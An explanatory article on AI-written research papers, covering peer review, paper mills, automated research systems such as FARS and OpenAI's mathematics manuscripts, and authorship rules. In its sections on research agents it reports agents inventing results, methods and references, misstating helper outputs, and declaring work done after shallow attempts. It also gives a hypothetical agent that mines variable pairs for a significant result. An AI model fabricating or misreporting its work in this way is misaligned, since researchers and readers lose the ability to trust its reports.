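# Automated academic writing: risks to authorship, research integrity and the volume of scientific literature

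## How research papers are credited, checked and published

Automated academic writing is the use of AI systems to write research papers and, increasingly, to carry out the research behind them. The journals, conferences and preprint servers that receive papers ("venues") developed when a paper took weeks or months of work. Much of how they assign credit and catch mistakes still depends on papers taking that much work.

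Researchers write papers to present a claim to other specialists, along with the methods and evidence needed to check it. A paper's date also helps settle who found something first. The people named as authors get credit for the work and must answer for it when a reader finds a mistake. Journals have formal rules about who qualifies as an author.

### From submission to retraction

Authors submit a manuscript to a journal editor, who reads it and decides whether to send it for peer review. A refusal at this stage is called a desk rejection. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* defines peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. The editor may accept or reject a manuscript against the reviewers' advice,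 and may reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts arise about its integrity.

The journal *Cyberpsychology* received 780 manuscripts in 2025 and desk-rejected 87% of them, after 13 days on average, according to its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026). The editors sent 100 out for review. Each of those needed at least two good reviews, so the editors sent about 21 invitations per manuscript, more than half of which nobody answered. Authors whose papers went to review waited 139 days on average for a first decision. Most of the papers the journal publishes go through several rounds of revision, and over the five years to 2025 it published about 9% of submissions. This is one selective journal, and others send a far larger share of submissions out for review.

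Reviewers work mostly from what the authors submit, so they can spot a weak design or an inflated conclusion but usually have to trust that the authors ran the analysis they describe. The ICMJE notes that some editors ask an independent statistician to reanalyse the data from a clinical trial, while others ask only whether outsiders can see the data.

Mistakes often surface only after publication. For a small one the journal prints a correction. While a serious question remains open, the editor can attach an expression of concern, which is a warning to readers. If the findings cannot stand, the journal retracts the paper, leaving a public notice that nobody should rely on it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors on when to do this. COPE (2020) told them to consider retraction when they had clear evidence of unreliable findings, whether the cause was fabrication or a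 major error such as a miscalculation, so a retraction is not in itself proof of cheating. COPE's 2025 revision put more weight on fraud. As Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports, the grounds now include authorship that nobody can verify and undisclosed involvement of AI. (Retraction Watch is a news site that also keeps the main database of retractions.)

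Journals retract few papers, and they do it slowly. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, examined more than 107 million works from 1992 to 2021. Journals had retracted about 0.12% of the papers from 2021, and in the last decade of the data the typical delay between publication and retraction was two years. The share of papers retracted has been doubling about every 5.6 years. Growth in the number of papers cannot explain a rising share, although closer scrutiny of papers might. The data end before ChatGPT brought AI writing to the general public in late 2022, so ChatGPT did not start the trend.

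### Preprints and moderation

Authors who do not want to wait months can post a preprint, a version that anyone can read before peer review. Many later send the same paper to a journal. The best-known preprint server is arXiv, which began in physics and now also covers other fields, including mathematics and computer science.

Preprint servers check submissions lightly, in a process called moderation. At arXiv, hundreds of volunteer subject experts check whether a submission is in the right category and whether professional researchers would plausibly want to read it. According to arXiv's page for *Volunteer Moderators*, if a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper is posted. At a journal, by contrast, a manuscript stays unpublished until an editor accepts it. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, aims to post papers within three days when volume allows,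 and its *Moderation Policy* states that it does no peer review.

A preprint has been screened for form and relevance, but nobody has vouched for its result. The system works only as long as most submissions come from people who took some care over them.

### Publish or perish

Researchers publish more papers than their findings require, largely because employers count them. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe how universities have gradually come to judge research by counting papers and citations and ranking journals, while university league tables push institutions to favour quantity. Some institutions have paid cash bonuses for each paper. ICMJE criticises committees for using the journal impact factor, roughly the number of citations that a journal's average recent article receives, to judge individuals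 for jobs, tenure and grants.

Researchers whose careers depend on such measures have good reason to split one paper into two. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research group that sent two manuscripts on the same index of body shape to different journals at the same time. One manuscript related the index to calcium deposits in the main abdominal artery, and the other related it to cognitive impairment. Both journals accepted them. Two sets of editors and reviewers did work that one set might have done, though nothing about the practice was fraudulent.

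Kate Travis, the managing editor of Retraction Watch, told a US House subcommittee in April 2026 that some scientists meet their publication goals by working harder, while others fabricate data or go to a paper mill. In the testimony, quoted in Future Campus' *A Bounty On Research Fraudsters*, Travis also faulted publishers for being slow to admit the problem and suggested that their own preference for publishing more papers might be one reason.

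A paper mill is a business that produces papers in bulk and sells authorship of them. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) summarise what investigators have learned since the first reports in the 2010s in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. The mills probably write from templates, changing only the technical terms in ready-made sentences. They invent data, reuse or doctor images, and may submit one manuscript to several journals at once. Customers listed as co-authors may never have met. Authorship can cost more in a journal with a higher impact factor. In *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*, Sami reports that Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, calls the business "literally organized crime" and blames the way institutions judge careers.

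Paper mills had done a lot of damage before AI could have contributed much to it. After the publisher Wiley bought a rival, Hindawi, it retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals within two years. Retractions continue elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) covers the journal's retractions in October 2026, fifteen months after its publisher stopped taking new submissions.

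It is hard to know how many mill papers remain in the literature. Scancar and colleagues trained a text classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers from cancer research, then applied it to 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%) as similar to the retracted papers. The researchers call this a statistical screen, not a finding of misconduct. That caution is needed because the classifier was right about nine times in ten on test papers, and even a small error rate on honest work would put tens of thousands of honest papers among those flagged. An earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole was 3%.

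### One paper, three histories

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that writes and answers in ordinary language and code. It is more sophisticated than a template and can produce a new manuscript each time, at almost no cost. A research agent, usually built around an LLM, carries out steps of the research by itself, such as searching the literature, running code and drafting the text. *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* (Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) describes AI tools for every stage from the first idea to peer review, and systems that attempt the whole sequence. It also warns that these tools produce plausible mistakes, and that a newcomer to a field may not know which parts of the output to question.

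The difference this makes depends a good deal on how people use the tools. For example, a hypothetical paper based on public survey data might report that adults who sleep less than six hours a night have higher blood pressure than those who sleep seven or eight. Real papers using the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) come close to this. The survey aims to recruit about 10,000 people in each two-year round and combines interviews with physical examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone may download the data. Suchak and colleagues collected 341 NHANES papers that each tied a single factor to a health condition, and sleep was one of the three most common factors.

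Suppose first that the researcher picks the question, decides which participants to exclude, fits the statistical model and writes the draft herself. English is her third language, so she asks an LLM to smooth the prose and then checks that it has not changed her meaning.

Or suppose she sets the question and the exclusions but hands the analysis to a research agent, which writes the code and returns a table of results. Checking the code, she finds that the agent treated 99, which the survey uses for "don't know", as 99 hours of sleep. She corrects the error, reruns the analysis and writes the paper using the new results.

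A researcher might type one sentence asking an AI agent for a publishable paper from her survey data. The agent tries a few dozen pairs of variables and chooses sleep and blood pressure because that pair gives a statistically significant result. It returns a finished manuscript with references, which she submits after skimming the abstract.

The version with polished prose is an AI-assisted paper because a person did the research and developed the argument. The supervised version is also AI-assisted, though it is closer to being machine-written. The version produced from a single prompt is a machine-written paper. An editor might have no way to tell which one they had received, since all three manuscripts could report the same numbers in much the same words.

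Authorship depends on who can answer for the work. If a reader asks why a paper leaves out people who take blood pressure tablets, a researcher who used AI only to polish her prose can explain, because she made that choice, and so can a researcher who supervised an AI agent. If someone generated the paper from a single prompt, there may be nobody who can explain the choice, even though the paper has a named author.

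A paper's honesty does not depend on how much of the work AI did. The one-prompt paper could be honest if the researcher wrote in her AI-use statement (the passage in which authors say what they used AI for) that an agent had done everything, and if the paper listed all the pairs the agent had tried. The paper she made by hand would be dishonest if she had tried the same dozens of pairs herself and then claimed that sleep had been her hypothesis from the start. Researchers have called this practice HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known, since the 1990s.

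An honest paper can still be a poor one. The survey measures sleep and blood pressure at about the same time, so it cannot show that one causes the other. Some links also appear by chance. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in twenty tests of a link that does not exist will come out positive, and a researcher who publishes one link at a time never has to adjust for the tests other people ran. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for 28 tests to 28 NHANES papers that had each reported a link with depression, only 13 of the links remained significant. The number 28 is debatable, because nobody knows how many other links people tested and never wrote up. The problem is the same whether a person or an agent ran the test, and an agent that made the correction would produce a better paper than a person who skipped it.

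The strain that volume puts on journals is not visible in any single paper, since one more study of sleep takes an editor little time. But a survey with 700 variables offers 244,650 possible pairs, and someone who has used a prompt to produce a paper on one pair can reuse it for another. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (2025) describes groups that appear to build a grid of survey variables and correlate them until they find a result. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted 11,577 more papers across nine large health datasets in 2025 than expected from the earlier trend. Even if all the additional papers had been honest, correct and properly credited, editors would still have had to find reviewers for them, which takes 21 invitations per paper at Cyberpsychology.

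## How a paper is produced automatically

Software could imitate research papers long before it could do research. In 2005 three graduate students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that fills sentence templates with random computer-science jargon and adds meaningless graphs and references. A conference accepted one of its papers. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 nonsense papers from conference proceedings after Cyril Labbé, a French computer scientist, recognised SCIgen's patterns in them. A specialist could see within a page that such a paper was gibberish, so probably nobody had read these papers closely before they were published.

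Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the AI Scientist in August 2024. It used LLMs for every step from proposing an idea and running the code to writing and reviewing the paper, but it started from code that people had prepared. Its 2025 successor, AI Scientist-v2, did not need the prepared code. Sakana submitted three of the new system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, which is usually lower for workshops than for the main conference, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the team's later account, lists contributors who read many AI-written papers to choose which to submit, so the success rate of one in three applies to hand-picked papers.

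The company Analemma began a continuous public run of its Fully Automated Research System (FARS) on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). FARS ran for 417 hours and completed 166 papers on 67 topics, all within AI. Analemma published all of the papers, including the bad ones, with their code and logs. Volunteers then wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers.

### The steps from question to manuscript

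Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe how the system gets from a topic to a paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report two experiments that show in detail what can go wrong. In each, they gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, six days, $3,000 of model credit, and separate credit for GPUs, the chips that do the heavy computing. Researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's version as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. One question was how far people can control the personas an LLM takes on. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the old, for a model that makes predictions from tables. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

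A pipeline first turns a topic into a question that an experiment can answer. Analemma gave FARS nine broad topics, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, and let it go beyond them, which it did in 94 of the 166 papers. One agent looks for gaps in the literature and drafts a proposal around a single hypothesis. Another argues against weak ideas, and a third accepts the proposal, rejects it or asks for changes. After repeated failures, the system passes on its best draft, so a weak idea can still become a paper. FARS also drops any question that would need people to label data, or more computing than its budget allows.

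Systems often fail at this stage by choosing a question that somebody has already answered. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 that handles only this stage. It extracts open problems from AI papers, generates hypotheses and checks whether existing research already covers them. Ideas can also look better in a proposal than in practice. Tang and colleagues cite work in which people rated LLM ideas as novel but less feasible than human ones, and the gap widened once somebody tried the ideas out. In the shadow evaluations, though, both experts found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

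The literature search takes the question and returns summaries of earlier work, which later steps use to choose comparisons and write the introduction. FARS searches open-access papers and public code, so it may miss research behind a paywall. In the shadow evaluations, the searches impressed both experts, but little of what they found appeared in the finished papers. One paper cited 16 works, while the human authors had cited 52, and the other cited 36 against 69. References can also be false, and 16 of the FARS reviews described invented ones.

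Next the system writes and runs code to carry out an experimental plan. It should end up with results and a log of how it got them. Tang and colleagues note that on long jobs AI models tend to rush through everything in one pass, or to declare a task finished after a shallow attempt. FARS therefore breaks the plan into small steps. It sets up the software, runs existing methods for comparison, tests its own method, and goes on to deeper analysis only if the evidence so far supports the hypothesis. Before each step a separate agent compares the intended work with the proposal, and afterwards ordinary software checks that the output is complete.

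Agents are now good at engineering. Those in the shadow evaluations repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they were much worse at deciding what to test. The persona agent planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, after small tests on artificially altered data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap". FARS has a similar weakness. About 93% of its reviews criticised the experiments, most often for covering too few datasets or failing to generalise.

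Agents also sometimes misreport what they did. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent made up or misstated a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five before they reached the paper.

FARS makes its graphs by running plotting scripts on the saved results, so a reader can trace each point back to a file. It makes diagrams of its methods with an image generator, using a written description. These diagrams are not drawn from data, so a reader would have to compare them with the code to check them. Figures may also be missing or disagree with the text. The persona agent's paper had no figures in its main part, while the human authors' paper had 15 there. About 13% of the FARS reviews mentioned internal contradictions, such as different numbers in the abstract, a table and a figure.

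One FARS agent first works out what the results support and writes an outline linking each claim to the experiment behind it. Another agent then writes the text section by section from that outline. This separation is meant to keep the writing agent from adding new claims, but it works only some of the time. Reviewers described made-up results in 21 reviews and invented methods or comparisons in 22. The prose scored better than the soundness of the work or the size of its contribution.

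In the shadow evaluations, experts criticized the prose even after the researchers had asked both agents for a more readable version. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the persona paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged". Both papers also exceeded the target conference's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Many pipelines review their own work before they finish. In the shadow evaluations, a separate agent received the manuscript and a conference's review form, and returned a score and a list of faults. It never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults the experts later named, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. Other automated reviewers are more lenient. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online tool, scored the FARS papers nearly two points higher on a ten-point scale than people did.

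The agents responded to those criticisms mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which left the papers honest but with little substance. A researcher who learned that her experiment was too small might have run a larger one. Neither agent started again, although each finished with more than half of its model credit unspent. The set-up may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

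### How good the finished papers are

The experts rejected both papers from the shadow evaluations, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent software and saw most of the same failures.

The study covered only two questions, which is a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Even with these limitations, a paper that draws a sweeping conclusion from a few small tests is still flawed. A better reason for caution is that the experiments used models from mid-2026. Stronger ones now exist, and the group plans to test some of them.

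The FARS reviewers used a scale borrowed from ICLR, which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the acceptance threshold. Their scores averaged 3.17, and none was above 6. Sixteen of the 140 papers (11.4%) had a mean score of 6, but that share overstates the system's performance because 14 of the 16 had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, 2 had a mean score of 6.

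Analemma organised the reviews itself, and two of the FARS paper's six authors are listed as reviewers. The volunteers chose which papers to review and were told not to mark a paper down for being short. They could compare each paper with its code, logs and raw output, which conference reviewers can rarely do. They recorded integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, mostly the ones with the lowest scores. Nobody put human-written papers through the same process, so it is hard to say how FARS compares with an ordinary doctoral student.

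### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI has done much better in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing open problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns certain infinite groups. An internal model found the arguments, and people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

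The next release was far larger. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That is about as little human effort as the one-prompt paper on sleep and blood pressure took, but some of these manuscripts settle questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

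OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. When some papers in a batch build on others and all are released at once, an error can spread quickly.

None of the three withdrawn papers had come with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Lean checks the theorem written in the code, so someone still has to confirm that it is the theorem in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. OpenAI had never claimed that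 it did. For example, the Lean code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, covers a corollary from partway through the paper. The corollary is an achievement in itself but falls short of the full conjecture.

A similar gap between code and text appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture holds that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also argues in the papers that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the Lean proof does not cover this claim.

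Ranking FARS against OpenAI's model on these numbers would be unfair, because OpenAI published papers on about one in eleven of the problems it had tried, whereas Analemma published everything FARS finished. The models also differed. But part of the contrast probably comes from the subject, since a proof contains what a reader needs to check it, while an experiment can run without errors and still test the wrong thing, which no program can yet reliably detect.

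### What a paper costs

The FARS run cost about $186,000, including GPU use, or about $1,120 per paper. The system finished a paper every two and a half hours. The agents in the shadow evaluations spent a little over $1,000 and about $1,200 on the model, not including GPU time.

In 2024, Sakana put the cost of a paper from its first AI Scientist at less than $15. Those papers were much worse. The Stanford tool gave 71 of them an average score of 2.29, compared with 5.00 for the FARS papers. A paper like the one on sleep and blood pressure would probably be nearer the low end of the cost range, since it needs only a free dataset and simple statistics.

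OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions for the ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 each. This excludes the work of preparing the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the October results took, on average, as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Because this is an average per result, it seems to exclude the attempts on the other nine-tenths of the problems, which may have used more computing in total than the successes did.

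AI has removed much of the effort of writing a plausible paper but left most of the work of checking one. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing used to work as a rough filter, because few people would spend months on something worthless. That effort no longer holds people back, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 sources, caution that easier production does not prove that people are submitting more papers.

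### Three products and how to check them

A manuscript with machine-written text may report research that nobody did, research that a machine did, or research that people did, and the problems differ in each case.

SCIgen's papers reported research that never happened, and so do many paper-mill products. An LLM can do this much more convincingly than SCIgen could. If asked for a study of sleep and blood pressure, it can supply a believable number of participants and a believable result without any data. Close reading may not reveal the fabrication, because invented numbers can be consistent with one another. A check has to establish that the work took place. Any reader can rerun the analysis in a paper based on a public survey. For a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial, an editor would need raw data and records from the time. Because an LLM can invent raw data as easily as text, the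 editor might also have to ask the hospital or university whether the study existed.

When a machine really did the research, the data and code exist, and rerunning the code is a sensible start, but it will not catch every error. The agent that misread "don't know" as 99 hours of sleep would make the same mistake on every run. The experts rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations, although each came with code for reproducing its results. Somebody has to compare the code with the method described in the paper and judge whether the experiment could support the conclusion. They also need to know what the agent tried and dropped.

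All this is slow work when the paper is the only guide. Ma points out that prose leaves out much of an argument's structure, so each reader has to work out again which evidence is meant to support which claim. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of the claims, assumptions and evidence alongside the paper. A mathematical proof is easier to check if Lean has accepted it, because the reader then only has to compare the theorem in the code with the theorem in the paper.

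When an LLM writes up research done by people, the text may be wrong even if the results are sound. The LLM might present a correlation as a cause, or mention a precaution that the researchers never took, simply because it usually appears in papers of that kind. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) tests for this by having AI agents write up research that has already been published. It then compares their versions with the original papers, scoring the presentation and looking for invented content. An editor cannot make that comparison for a new submission, which has no original, but the researchers can check the draft against their own notes and results. Asking for the code would not replace this check, because the code may be correct even when the text is wrong.

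One manuscript can need more than one of these checks. An agent might run its main experiment properly, make up results for a rival method it never got to work, and overstate the difference in the abstract. Rerunning the main experiment would not reveal either problem.

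## Who can be named as the author

Many of these checks end with questions to the people named in the byline. When people did their own research, whoever deserved the credit could usually answer them. A research agent can do most of the work but cannot take responsibility for any of it.

### The four criteria

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets out four widely accepted criteria, all of which an author has to meet. In the current version of the recommendations, which ICMJE (2026) issued in January, an author must have:

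- contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
- drafted the paper, or reviewed it "critically for important intellectual content";
- given final approval to the version that the journal will publish;
- agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that somebody properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

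Raising the money, running the research group or correcting the English does not make someone an author, although the acknowledgements can mention these contributions. ICMJE's drafting criterion now asks for "reviewing" where it once asked for "revising", so a person who only reads the draft closely and sends comments can more easily qualify. Editors are not supposed to decide who qualifies. ICMJE leaves that to the authors and refers disputes to the institution where they did the research. A researcher who works alone with an AI agent has no co-author who could start a dispute.

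In the version of the sleep paper where the LLM only corrected the researcher's language, she meets every authorship criterion. A human editor who did the same work as the LLM would not qualify as an author either. The researcher also qualifies in the supervised version, because she planned the study, corrected the code and wrote the text. The agent ran the analysis in that version, and a statistician who had done as much would meet the contribution criterion. ICMJE would then expect the researcher to offer the statistician a chance to work on the draft and approve it.

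The one-prompt paper is harder. The agent picked the question, ran the analysis and wrote every word, so it meets the criteria for contribution and drafting. But Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that only someone who can make an informed choice based on their own values can validly consent to publication. On that view, the agent cannot give final approval or agree to be accountable. The researcher can do both by ticking boxes on the submission form, but she contributed only a dataset and one sentence of instructions, and skimming an abstract is not critical review. Neither of them therefore meets all four criteria, since each meets only the two that the other fails.

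Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem. They want to prevent it by having people do more of the research from the start. If it is too late for that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat the experiment. Doing this for the one-prompt sleep paper would make it more like the supervised version, and probably a better paper.

The remedy makes less sense when a finished result is already correct. If a mathematician added a remark to one of OpenAI's single-prompt proofs to qualify as its author, the result would be no more correct. At a statistics conference in August 2026, an audience member asked a panel of journal editors how to credit an AI system for correct and creative research. Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Publishing* that two of the editors acknowledged AI may eventually supply a major share of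 such work. Current rules provide no way to credit AI for it, and the panel did not find one.

### The case against AI authors

Some researchers tried naming the software as an author. *Pushing the Boundaries of Scientific Research with the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists four early examples. One is a June 2022 essay on the French preprint server HAL, with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, as co-author. ChatGPT came out that November, and by December it was one of twelve authors of a preprint on medical education. Chesterman and Loy call the people behind such papers provocateurs and report that most of the articles were withdrawn.

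The publisher Elsevier barred AI authors in February 2023 in response to papers of this kind, according to *No artificial intelligence authors, for now* (Hufton, 2023). *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*, a comparison of four publishers' policies, found that all four bar AI authors.

According to COPE (2023), an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. It is also not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a licence agreement. The human authors are therefore fully responsible for the manuscript, including any part that a tool produced. arXiv likewise holds each author individually responsible for the whole paper.

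None of these reasons depends on how much the AI contributed, so a model that designed an experiment would be ruled out as an author for the same reasons as a grammar checker.

Resnik and colleagues argue that an AI agent that fabricates data cannot be held accountable, because it does not understand a duty in the way people do and has no inner motivation to fulfil it. They compare it to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but is not to blame, because it cannot yet act on moral principles. The parent had a duty to supervise and can be at fault. The researchers concede that some philosophers set a lower standard for moral agency, and that future systems might meet even the higher one.

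An editor can refuse to list an AI system as an author without a theory of moral agency. Someone has to face an investigation if the numbers turn out to be invented, and answer letters about the paper years later, when the developer may have retired the model. A university can dismiss a researcher who cheats, but it has no comparable way to discipline software. This practical argument seems stronger than the one based on moral agency, since it would still apply to a system that fully understood its duties.

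Both versions assume that human authors can answer for their papers. Levy (2024) doubts this in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. In a large medical study, the person who analyses the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and a doctor running one site of a trial may be unable to comment on the rest. Often nobody can verify that every part was done properly. One 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination had more than 15,000 authors. Levy argues that if accountability means being able to vouch for the whole paper, journals would have to exclude many human authors as well as AI.

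ICMJE's wording also allows a weaker reading, under which an author only has to make sure that somebody looks into a problem. Levy finds this too weak, because a research coordinator who had no part in the study could do it. But the coordinator would still fail the contribution criterion, so the weaker reading would not extend authorship to people who did not contribute. According to a blog post from the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics at Uppsala University, Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied to Levy that responsibility is a reasonable requirement if interpreted realistically, and that AI cannot meet it.

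Levy describes three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a requirement for authorship, in which case some AI systems may already deserve to be authors. They could enforce it strictly and move many contributors into a lesser category, "authorship-lite". Or they could hold each author accountable only for her own contribution, which is closest to current practice and still excludes AI.

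Making each author accountable for only their own part of a paper works only if a person is responsible for every part. In the supervised sleep paper, the agent did the analysis. If the researcher answered only for the design and the text, no one would answer for the mistake about 99 hours of sleep, so she has to answer for the agent's work as well as her own.

### Naming the AI for the sake of accuracy

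A byline that omits the AI system that did the work can mislead readers, so some writers call the system a ghost author, the usual term for someone who did the work but goes unnamed. Resnik and colleagues object that the term assumes what it is meant to prove, namely that software can have an author's rights and duties. They would instead name the system as a tool in the methods section.

People disagree partly because authorship serves several purposes. *What's the point of authors?* distinguishes five: allocating credit, giving the paper a speaker, helping readers judge its credibility, supporting accountability and creating an intellectual marketplace. Naming an AI system as an author would help readers judge credibility, because if they knew that an agent had run the analysis, they would know to look for the mistakes agents make. But a system with no career has no use for credit, and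 naming it doesn't give readers a person to hold accountable. An AI-use statement can identify what each system did without confusing readers about who is accountable for the result. The Agents4Science conference instead required AI systems to be listed as first authors.

Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a tracking number, much like the ORCID identifiers that distinguish researchers with similar names. If papers from one system kept showing the same bias, somebody could use the number to find its other papers. But developers keep updating these systems, and it is unclear when an updated agent should count as a new one.

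### The person who gave the instructions

Most of the rules deal more with the AI than with the person using it. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, compare two invented professors. Smith gives a junior researcher a thesis, a rough structure and some key references, and asks for a draft. She criticises it, checks the citations, approves the final version and signs as senior author without having written any of it. Jones does the same with an LLM. Smith meets ICMJE's criteria, and plenty of real senior authors work as she does. Hurshman and colleagues argue that if Jones contributed the same things, she is an author too, and that anyone who denies this must also deny that Smith is one.

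The argument is sound for the cases it covers, and it fits what many editors want. The panel that Yan and colleagues describe kept asking whether the named authors understood the work, had verified it and could answer for it, and did not try to measure how much text a machine had produced. *From prohibition to integration* (Kirov, Marinchev and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats intellectual leadership as the mark of an author. But the argument covers only people who do what Jones did, and the researcher with the one-prompt paper supplied no thesis and criticised nothing.

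Even for Jones, signing alone is a heavier commitment. If a reader questions a passage in Smith's paper, Smith can ask Charlie, who has his own reputation to protect, how he arrived at it. An LLM can also produce an explanation, but it may be made up on the spot. Jones and Smith also submit to a bioethics journal, where close reading can check much of a paper because the argument is on the page. Close reading of the supervised sleep paper would not have revealed the error with the code 99. Someone who takes the senior author's role in a data paper has to check the code too, or find a person who can.

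### Credit by task, with a guarantor

In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) proposes separating credit from accountability entirely. Schuklenk, an editor of the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, wants every manuscript to have a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. Journals would no longer consider how the text was produced, and universities and funders could investigate who deserves credit if they wished. Drummond Rennie and colleagues at the medical journal *JAMA* argued for accountable guarantors in the 1990s, when the concern was human co-authors.

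A guarantor does not need to have done any of the research. Even the one-prompt sleep paper could have one if the researcher checked it properly afterwards. This solves the problem of having no eligible author without pretending that she designed the study.

Schuklenk is right that editors cannot establish who wrote a sentence, but they have a reason to ask how a paper came about, because the answer affects what they need to check. A guarantor could truthfully vouch for every number and source in the one-prompt paper without mentioning the other pairs of variables the agent tried.

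Journals can already record part of this with the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), which divides research into fourteen roles, including conceptualization, software, formal analysis and writing the original draft. A paper can state who filled each role. For the supervised sleep paper, the researcher would claim conceptualization and writing, and say in her AI-use statement that an agent produced the software and the first analysis. CRediT does not define authorship, and ICMJE notes that contribution statements leave open how much, and how good, a contribution must be to qualify someone as an author. With a guarantor in place, that question would matter less to the journal, but it would still matter to people making hiring decisions.

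A guarantor's assurance that a paper is sound means little unless the guarantor has checked it and has something to lose. Journals retract so few papers that signing one without reading it carries little risk. Research institutions could raise that risk through misconduct findings. US federal rules allow such a finding against someone who was reckless, even without intent to deceive, and Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI for research without reviewing the output is reckless. They also admit that charging a scientist over something an AI agent fabricated would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on when carelessness becomes recklessness.

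There is also a limit to how much work one person can vouch for. Some authors send Schuklenk two or three full-length manuscripts a week, or 100 to 150 a year, on widely different topics. An author who spent forty hours a week only on these manuscripts would have 13 to 20 hours for each. Checking forty references at ten minutes each would take almost seven of those hours, leaving the rest for the argument, the data and, in some cases, learning a new field.

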